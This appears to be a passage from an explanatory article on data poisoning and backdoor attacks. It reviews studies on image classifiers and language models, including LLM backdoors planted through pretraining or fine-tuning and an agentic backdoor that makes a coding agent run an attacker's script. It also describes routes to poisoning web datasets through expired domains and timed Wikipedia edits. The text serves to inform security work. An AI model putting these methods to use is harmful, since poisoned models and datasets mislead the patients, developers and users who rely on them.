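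In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg changed the labels. Their first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks misclassified at least 99.91% of the digits with the trigger. In networks trained to read every digit with the trigger as the next one up, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

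The traffic-sign version used 8,612 photographs of American signs and three triggers, each about the size of a sticky note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without poison and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. When the researchers retrained one of their poisoned networks on Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

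BadNets assumes a stronger attacker than the contractor. In its scenario, a customer outsources the whole training process, and the researchers adjusted the training settings for some of the digit attacks until the error converged. The contractor can only alter scans, so the attack must work with whatever settings the company chooses.

### Triggers on correctly labelled images

Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets method using only images that already belonged to the attacker's class. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The linear example suggests making the poisoned images harder to classify without the trigger.

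They did this in two ways. One used a generative network to blend an image slightly towards another class, so that a bird, for example, moved towards a different animal but was still recognisable as a bird. The other added a small perturbation chosen to maximise the loss of a separately trained classifier. They then added the trigger and kept the correct label. They also made the trigger fainter, and repeated it in all four corners so that random crops and flips would not remove it. An attacker can use a faint trigger in training, where people may inspect the images, and a stronger one after training.

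Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, choose images that are already difficult and change them only by adding the trigger. Their attacker has only the images of one class and knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker uses a publicly available network to compute each image's features, then puts the trigger on the images whose features are furthest from those of their nearest neighbours in the class. In the hospital example, these might be healthy scans of patients with old scars or unusual anatomy. On CIFAR-10, with the trigger on 10% of one class (1% of the training set), a BadNets-style patch succeeded 45% of the time when placed on randomly chosen images and 92% when placed on difficult ones. For a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, the success rate rose from 38% to 61%.

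A third approach is to change the trigger. In the methods above it is an arbitrary pattern, and the model needs many examples to connect it to the class. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead compute a pattern that already looks to a network like strong evidence for the class:

$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

In this formula, $t$ is the class the attacker chose, $D_t$ is a set of images from that class, and $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate model. The attacker trains the surrogate on public images of other things, tunes it briefly on $D_t$, and looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate more confident that each image in $D_t$ belongs to $t$. The attacker adds this pattern to a few training images, and later adds it at three times the strength to any image the attacker wants the model to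 misclassify.

Zeng and colleagues altered 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the resulting model put 97.4% of images from other classes into the attacker's class when they carried the trigger. On images without the trigger, its accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained without poison. With the same number of altered images, the attack success rate was 3.2% for Turner and colleagues' method and 88.1% for BadNets with changed labels. Zeng and colleagues also altered three of 12,454 celebrity photographs in another training set and achieved a success rate of 99.9%.

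An engineer who checks accuracy class by class has a somewhat better chance of noticing a crude clean-label backdoor. Zeng and colleagues found that an arbitrary trigger needed to be on about 70% of the images in a class, and poisoning that many makes the model worse at recognising ordinary images of that class. With the Narcissus attack, however, accuracy for the poisoned class was 94.1%, slightly higher than the 93.6% without poison.

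### Flipped labels and backdoors side by side

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared crude sabotage with backdoors under the same conditions. The experiments used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures in the same format. The models were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

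For label flipping, the researchers picked training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they put a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of randomly chosen images and changed their labels to class 0. They measured the backdoor's success on test images from the other nine classes with the square added. The three figures in each cell of the table are for poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a minus sign means accuracy went up.

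| Dataset and model | Accuracy without poison | Points lost to flipped labels | Points lost to backdoor | Backdoor success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 / 4.15 / 7.05 | −0.05 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84 |
| MNIST, support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 / 3.55 / 4.95 | 0.70 / −0.15 / 1.15 | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.75 | −0.05 / 0.30 / 0.50 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
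| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 / 3.20 / 5.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 / 0.95 | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 / 6.60 / 6.00 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 3.30 | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 / 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.70 / 0.10 | 99.22 / 100 / 100 |

Label flipping lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by between 1.9 and 7.05 percentage points, enough to make an engineer who knew the expected accuracy suspicious. The backdoor worked at least 96.67% of the time and usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. The exception was the support vector machine at the highest poisoning rate, which lost 1.15 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The random forest was the most accurate model, and flipped labels hardly affected it, yet its backdoor success rate was at or near 100%. Khan and Abusaqer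 conclude that a model's quality on ordinary data is a poor indicator of its security.

With 2,000 test images and one random seed, differences of less than about a percentage point may be due to chance. Chance could also explain why the losses do not always grow with the poisoning rate. The experiment flipped labels at random, and an attacker who chose which labels to flip would do more damage.

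Khan and Abusaqer's experiment tests only whether the poison can be hidden from the engineer. Anyone who looked at the training images could see it, for example in a seven with a white square in the corner that is labelled as a zero. Khan and Abusaqer describe their models as classical baselines and leave clean-label attacks and neural networks to future work.

### Do the attacks survive ordinary training?

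Most of the success rates above come from experiments that the attacks' inventors designed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) examined how much such rates depended on the experimental design. They recreated the original set-ups of four clean-label attacks, then changed one detail at a time, running 100 trials per test. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope, Turner and colleagues' perturbation method, and a "hidden trigger" backdoor, whose poisons look clean but have the features of an image with the trigger.

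The attacks succeeded much less often when the training setup or the target image changed. When the victim used the most common training algorithm and augmented its images, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Hidden trigger fell from 69% to 18% against a more modern network. Mirroring the target image reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack would probably work poorly for someone who has only an old scan of a patient. Some of the supposedly clean images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable. Limiting pixel changes to 8 levels out of 255 weakened every attack.

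Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under common rules, with that limit on pixel changes, ordinary augmentation, and 1% of the images poisoned. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Attack | Original set-up, recreated | Last layer trained, network known | Last layer trained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
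| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye polytope | not tested | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Turner and colleagues' backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Bullseye polytope remained strong when the attacker knew the feature layers, while gradient matching was the only attack that often worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, bullseye polytope succeeded more often than gradient matching against networks trained from scratch (44% to 32%), although it was not designed for that setting. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods posed no practical threat but some of the recent ones gave cause for concern.

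Geiping and colleagues improved on the 26% in their own run of the benchmark. Poison designed on a single architecture had succeeded only about 8% of the time against one of the three victim networks. When they designed it on six networks of three different types, that figure rose to 35% and the average over all three victims rose to 41%. Zeng and colleagues addressed another part of the objection with Narcissus. They trained their victims with ordinary augmentation and gave the attacker no training images outside the chosen class.

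In the most recent check, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 to test a defence in *SAGE*. Their figures for undefended models suggest that the stronger attacks survive modern training. Over three limits on pixel changes, from 8 to 22 levels, bullseye polytope succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, gradient matching in 75% to 100%, and feature collision in only 15% to 35%. Narcissus reached 91% and three versions of Wicked Oddities 90% to 94%, all against networks trained from scratch with random crops and flips.

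The figures for bullseye polytope and gradient matching come from only 20 trials per setting, under conditions that favoured the attacker. For bullseye polytope, the attacker had the same feature layers that the victim would use, and for gradient matching, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure. Han and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the attacker did not know the victim's network, where the success rate of bullseye polytope had fallen from 85% to 8.5%. A contractor who could guess which public network the company would start from would have a much better chance of success.

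The backdoor attacks require less knowledge of the victim, but their success rates still vary with the training recipe. With the same share of images poisoned, the blended trigger succeeded 61% of the time in tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 94% of the time in tests by Han and colleagues.

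## How much poison is enough?

One poisoned image among 1,801 was enough to make a dog-versus-fish classifier misjudge a chosen photograph, whereas the warfarin attack used one invented record for every four real ones. Researchers usually report such figures as a poisoning rate, which suggests that a larger training set needs proportionally more poison. If so, the company can force the contractor to poison twice as many scans by collecting twice as many, but the extra scans won't help if success depends on the number of poisoned scans rather than their share of the training set.

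### The bound of Kearns and Li

In 1985 Leslie Valiant, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, proposed a simple model of a corrupted training set. Each example is honest with probability $1-\eta$. Otherwise an adversary, who knows the true rule and has unlimited computing power, supplies any input with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner in this model can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ for every possible distribution of inputs once

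$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

A company that wants an error below 10% can tolerate malicious examples only if they make up less than 1/11, or about 9%, of its training data. Neither more data nor a better algorithm raises this limit.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that needs only two inputs. Suppose hospitals produced only two scans, a common one that makes up 90% of cases and a rare one that makes up 10%. Two diagnostic rules agree on the common scan and disagree on the rare one, and one of the rules is correct. In a training set of 1,100 scans, 1,000 are honest, and about 100 of those are the rare scan with its correct label. The adversary fills the remaining 100 places with the rare scan and the wrong label. The learner therefore sees the rare scan about 100 times with each label. The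 data would look the same if the other rule were correct, so the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%.

A learner can come close to this limit. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026), choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes keeps the error to about $\eta/(1-\eta)$, given enough data, and no method does better if the model must always give the same answer to the same input. A model that may answer at random can halve the error. If it flipped a fair coin on the rare scan, its overall error would be 5% whichever rule was correct. Kearns and Li believed that their results covered such models, but the coin flip shows that this limit does not apply to them. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) puts the limit on the poisoned share of the data at $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$,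 or about 17% for a 10% error target, which matches Blanc's result for random answers.

In Valiant's model, the adversary may replace only randomly selected examples. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary has a fixed budget and chooses the examples. Choosing them makes the attack stronger. If the adversary can inspect the clean dataset before choosing, the lowest error a deterministic model can guarantee is twice the corrupted share, according to Blanc. Corrupting 5% of the data can therefore force an error of 10% in the worst case.

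Random mistakes do far less harm. If a careless radiologist flips each label with probability $\eta$, a rule whose true error is $R$ will disagree with the labels at a rate of

$$\eta + R\,(1-2\eta)$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, this rate rises with $R$, so the best rule still has the fewest disagreements, but the learner needs more data to find it. In the bound Diochnos derives, the number of examples grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is 25 when the radiologist gets 40% of the labels wrong.

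### What the worst case leaves out

The proof of the bound depends on an artificial setting in which one disputed scan appears repeatedly. Blanc points out that, in practice, a developer could record the right answer for any input that common. So the bound does not mean that 9% poison will ruin any given dataset, or that 8% is harmless.

Ordinary training can also do much worse than the theory allows. If some rule fits the clean data perfectly and the poison equals 3% of that data, a learner that finds the rule with the fewest training mistakes should have an error of about 3%. When Suya and colleagues added that much poison to the Enron emails, the error of a support vector machine rose by 31.9 percentage points. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can take an impractical amount of computing, so a support vector machine minimises hinge loss instead. A few extreme examples can add as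 much to that loss as many ordinary mistakes.

The bound also applies only to overall error, so a model can meet a 10% error target and still misjudge the one patient's scan the contractor cares about.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) deals with single inputs. Suppose the most efficient learner possible needs $n$ clean examples to classify a certain scan correctly, and the company has $N$ examples, some of which may be poisoned. The paper conjectures that no defence can guarantee the right answer against more than $N/n$ poisoned examples, to within a constant factor.

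If 50 examples are enough to learn what a large, obvious tumour looks like, a company with 10,000 scans could tolerate roughly 200 poisoned ones. For a rare disease that takes 2,000 examples to learn, the figure is about five. These estimates are $N/n$, the number of scans divided by the number needed to learn the condition. The ratio arises because the company could split its scans into 200 groups of 50, train a model on each group, and take a majority vote. Each poisoned scan can spoil only one model, so an attacker needs about 100 poisoned scans to change the result. Some defences with guarantees work this way.

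Researchers have proved the conjecture only in special cases, such as tasks where the learner has to memorise every answer separately. Suya and colleagues also think it overstates the power of indiscriminate poisoning. Each input has its own lethal dose, and poison that works on one input may do nothing to another, so an attacker may be unable to affect every input with the same set.

For a given scan, $n$ is fixed, so the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the training set. But this describes the best possible defence, and a company that trains one model on all its scans in the usual way doesn't have that protection.

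### 250 documents

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smallest models with half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

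The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models per setting, 72 in all. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted a model that produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text.

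The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity after the trigger by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

Pretraining on text, however, differs from ordinary labelled classification. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every token serves as the label for the text that precedes it, and an attacker who writes a document controls both. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and each contained hundreds of examples of gibberish following the trigger. There is therefore no reason to expect that 250 altered scans would be the right number to poison a chest-scan classifier.

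### Separating count from share in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on prompts paired with correct responses. This is closer to training on labeled scans. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

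When the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, the attack's success rate depended on how many there were. Adding a hundred times more clean data hardly changed the success rate. The researchers fitted a formula to the results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth. They warn that slightly different results could have produced a different formula.

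The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, this time with a trigger that switched the model's answers from English to German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The evidence for the largest dataset is thin because each setting was run only once or twice.

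The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

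In the Llama experiment, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, for every poisoned example. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was ordinary material unrelated to harmful requests. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute the poison, but it did not test the effect of a large number of extra refusals. The German experiment partly addresses this question, because its clean data consisted of English questions with English answers.

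*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold with a different attack. The attack added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each request with the one-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. After about 50 such examples, the fine-tuned models almost always began with "Sure" when the trigger was present. The Llama models often then gave a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure". The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

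### A backdoor that needed far more

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complicated behavior than producing gibberish. They wanted to make an agent that operates a computer by typing commands download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave every model clean fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

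One trigger was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent processes. The other was any file path containing the company name "anthropic", which might occur in a user's own request. The most effective poison stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, for example in a fake note about a software update. These are the success rates for that version after all the later training, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

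| Model size (parameters) | Rare string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | File path, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.4 | 4.0 | 10.9 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion | 1.8 | 10.5 | 50.9 | 92.7 |

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. Souly and colleagues reduced the success rate of their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30% with about 100 examples of German questions answered in English. Those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, whereas nothing in Hu and colleagues' later training contradicted the attacker's rule.

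Many of the other results were close to zero. When the poison consisted of sample conversations instead of prose, the largest model's results were 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, even with 32 attempts. Results also varied greatly between runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger.

Smaller doses had even less effect. With 250 documents, the success rate after later training was 0.0% in all five combinations of model size and trigger that the researchers tried. With 2,500 documents, the final 32-attempt success rate was at most 0.1% in the smaller models and 1.4% in the largest. It was 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which other researchers have shown an attacker can achieve in web-scale datasets.

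So 250 documents are not always enough, but these results don't refute the constant-number finding. The poisoning rates imply that the documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The behaviour was also harder to learn and had to survive later training. In the main experiment, all three models had the same number and share of poisoned documents, so it can't show which of the two matters.

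Two of the smaller experiments seem to suggest that the poisoned share of the training data matters more than the number of poisoned documents. With the rare-string trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a final success rate of 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. However, the same number of documents gave 0.6% in the smallest model, where their share was highest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary so much between runs that the differences may be due to chance.

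### When clean data dilutes the poison

The linear classifier with the bright-square trigger shows why extra clean scans might not weaken a backdoor. Training on a scan without the square leaves $v$, the weight that the model gives to the square, unchanged. Suppose that training goes through the data once and that each scan with the square, if its label is "do not refer", raises $v$ by

$$0.1 \times (1-p)$$

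where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to that label.

If the contractor can relabel tumour scans that would score −4 without the square, and the other weights stay fixed, about 50 poisoned scans raise $v$ to 4. A tumour scan with the square then has a 50% chance of being classified "do not refer". About 130 poisoned scans raise the chance to 88%. The number of poisoned scans needed is the same whether the company has 1,000 clean scans or 100,000. Doubling the step size from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves that number, which fits what Souly and colleagues found about the learning rate.

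If the contractor has to leave the labels correct and puts the square on healthy scans that already score +4, raising $v$ to 4 takes about 29,000 such scans.

Clean data weakens the attack when it contradicts the attacker's rule. Many X-ray films carry a letter L or R to mark the patient's side. If the contractor used one of these letters as the trigger, every clean tumour film with that letter would push $v$ back down, and the balance between clean and poisoned films would matter, as it does in the two-scan proof. The fine-tuning experiments did not test this, because none of their clean examples contained the trigger. Targeted poisoning of an ordinary-looking scan should also get harder as the training set grows, because a larger set contains more clean scans that resemble the target.

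## How do attackers reach training data, and what does a stolen copy give them?

Most poisoning experiments start by giving the attacker control of some training examples. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider could get poisoned examples into a dataset. The contractor in the chest-scan case already has access because the company hands over the files. How other attackers can gain access depends on where the developer gets its data.

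### Insiders and suppliers

People who prepare training data have the access that the experiments assume, but what they can do with it depends on their job. A labelling firm receives scans and returns only labels, so its staff could flip labels but could not hide a perturbation in the images. The contractor who converts the files may be able to alter the images but not the labels. If the company keeps the two jobs apart, neither supplier can both put a bright square on a tumour scan and relabel it "do not refer".

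Cinà and colleagues recommend allowing only trusted people to change or approve training data, and keeping a log of who handled which files. They also suggest collecting data at varying times and places, which makes it less likely that an untrustworthy supplier's data gets in. A log would help less against the contractor, who had to open and save every scan to do the job.

Several organisations can also use federated learning to train a shared model without pooling their data. If five hospitals did this, one could poison its own scans, and the other four could not inspect them.

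### Feedback from users

Some products keep learning from the people who use them. If the scan classifier had a button for correcting its answers and the company retrained it on the corrections, anyone with a hospital login could submit false labels.

The best-known example of hostile feedback is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was supposed to learn more about language as more people chatted with it. Within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it, and Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft then shut it down.

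Cinà and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as evidence that people already carry out poisoning attacks, but nobody outside Microsoft knows exactly what happened. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" without explaining how it worked. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" and that Tay both repeated and learned what came next. If Tay only repeated what it was told, users were abusing a feature and the model itself need not have changed.

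In Cinà and colleagues' other example, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, falsely labeled "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search results.

### Buying expired domains

Developers of large image models often train on pictures from the web. The datasets may contain hundreds of millions of images, and the maintainers usually don't distribute the images themselves because of cost, privacy and copyright. Instead, they publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and every user downloads the pictures separately. The picture at an address may have changed since the maintainers first saw it.

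Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the name expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can put any picture at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will receive it. The attacker cannot change the caption, which is in the published list, but can choose domains whose pictures have captions that suit the attack.

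To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Prices are from July 2023. These are the figures for seven of the datasets:

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads a month (at least) |
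|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

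The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the expired domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but they poisoned none because they served no pictures.

The researchers then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They trained a model to match pictures with captions, which it could then use to classify a new picture by choosing the label that fit best. The captions therefore served much the same purpose as labels. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, all on domains that could have been bought for $1,000 in total. The model gave the attacker's label to the chosen picture 60% of the time. A second test, which tried to make a safety filter wrongly flag a harmless picture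 as unsuitable for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time. These success rates are less certain than the prices because training on so many images is expensive, and the researchers trained only one model for each aim.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

An attacker who cannot control a page for long may still be able to change it just before it is copied into a training set. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a bad edit that is present when an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

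At the time of the study, the program copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. It took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach article $i$:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, which Wikimedia publishes live, and the term in brackets is how long the program took to reach the same article last time. If it took five hours then, it will take about five hours now. Wikipedia does not publish when each article was copied, but the attacker can estimate it from which edits the last snapshot included. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes.

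An edit fails if the attacker makes it after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverses it first. Carlini and colleagues examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. They calculated that 6.5% of edits would succeed if the attacker tried once on every article. This figure is cautious because they counted only edits that were made before the earliest likely copying time and would survive until the latest.

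An attacker is unlikely to reach 6.5% of Wikipedia because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses, but most attacks need far less. The researchers made the same calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 easier to poison than English, mainly because smaller encyclopedias have more predictable snapshots. The median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. The researchers made no edits, so the success rate is an estimate.

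### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about both attacks. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, now come with a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The researchers also updated img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. It now has an option to check the hashes and reject any image that an attacker has swapped.

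But harmless changes to an image also alter its hash. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on a match would lose over 60% of the available images. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but attackers can design images to fool them.

Adoption of hashes has also been patchy. PubFig and FaceScrub already had them, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had none. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, and Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies but reported no change to the snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot. Holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted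 editors could correct it would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth.

Checking file hashes would not have protected the chest-scan company, because it had hired the contractor to convert and crop the images, and that legitimate work would change every file.

### Public repositories

Many developers download complete datasets from Hugging Face, the main public host for open models and training data. Anyone can upload a dataset there, so an attacker can publish a poisoned one under a plausible name. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a security research paper from Microsoft, describes how poisoned datasets and partly trained models can make a coding agent run malicious commands on its user's computer. It does not report an attack on a customer.

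An attacker might also take over an account that developers already trust. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working passwords and access keys in 6,003 of them. Some opened cloud storage, and others allowed the holder to change widely used software. Ayrey did not count poisoned examples, but a key with permission to change stored files could be used to poison them. Protest groups work without keys by posting false material where scrapers will collect it. One such group on Reddit had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

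### What a stolen copy is good for

A thief who can read the company's scans but not alter them cannot use that access to poison the classifier. The copy is useful for planning an attack that the thief or someone else will deliver another way.

The six-number classifier shows why. It has 1, 2 and 3 in class A, 7, 8 and 9 in class B, and a boundary at 5. An attacker wants it to classify 5.2 as A and can add one example. With a stolen copy, the attacker can calculate that any number above 3.6 labeled A will work, and can pick 3.7, which looks normal next to 1, 2 and 3.

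Suppose the attacker has seen only 1, 2, 7 and 8. The same calculation now gives a number above 5.7, which would work but is easier to notice. An attacker who has seen only 2, 3, 8 and 9 would put the boundary at 5.5, conclude that the model already classifies 5.2 as A, and do nothing. Partial knowledge can therefore make an attack easier to detect or make it fail.

With real images, the thief would train a surrogate model on the stolen scans and use it to choose which ones to alter. Having the whole collection makes that choice easier. The thief can then test the poison by adding it to the copy, training several models, and checking that each one gets the target wrong without losing accuracy on clean data. If the poison fails, the thief can try again without the company seeing the failed attempts.

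A thief can also skip the original victim, alter the stolen copy, and sell it or post it online as the genuine dataset. The company's own classifier would be unaffected, but anyone who trained on the altered copy would get the poison. Buyers would find it hard to check, because the owner of a private dataset has no reason to publish hashes for it. (Whether thieves may keep a model that they train on stolen data themselves is a separate legal question.)

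### How much does knowledge of the training set help?

It depends on the attack. The table compares results from experiments described earlier.

| What the attacker knew | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set and the type of network | Gradient matching on CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| The whole training set but not the network | Gradient matching on Google's Cloud AutoML | 1 run in 5 |
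| None of the images used to train the victim's feature layers | Bullseye polytope | 20–25% |
| The images of one class | Narcissus backdoor | 97.4% |
| The images of one class | Visible patch on difficult images | 92% |
| Nothing beyond the examples altered | White square with changed labels | 97–100% |

The experiments used different datasets and gave the attackers different powers (in the last one, for example, the attacker could change labels), so the rows are not a controlled comparison. A plausible reason for the pattern is that the first three attacks require the attacker to predict how the victim's network will represent one chosen input, while in a backdoor attack the poisoned examples contain most of what the model needs to learn the attacker's rule. Cinà and colleagues similarly say that the original BadNets attack requires virtually no knowledge of the target model.

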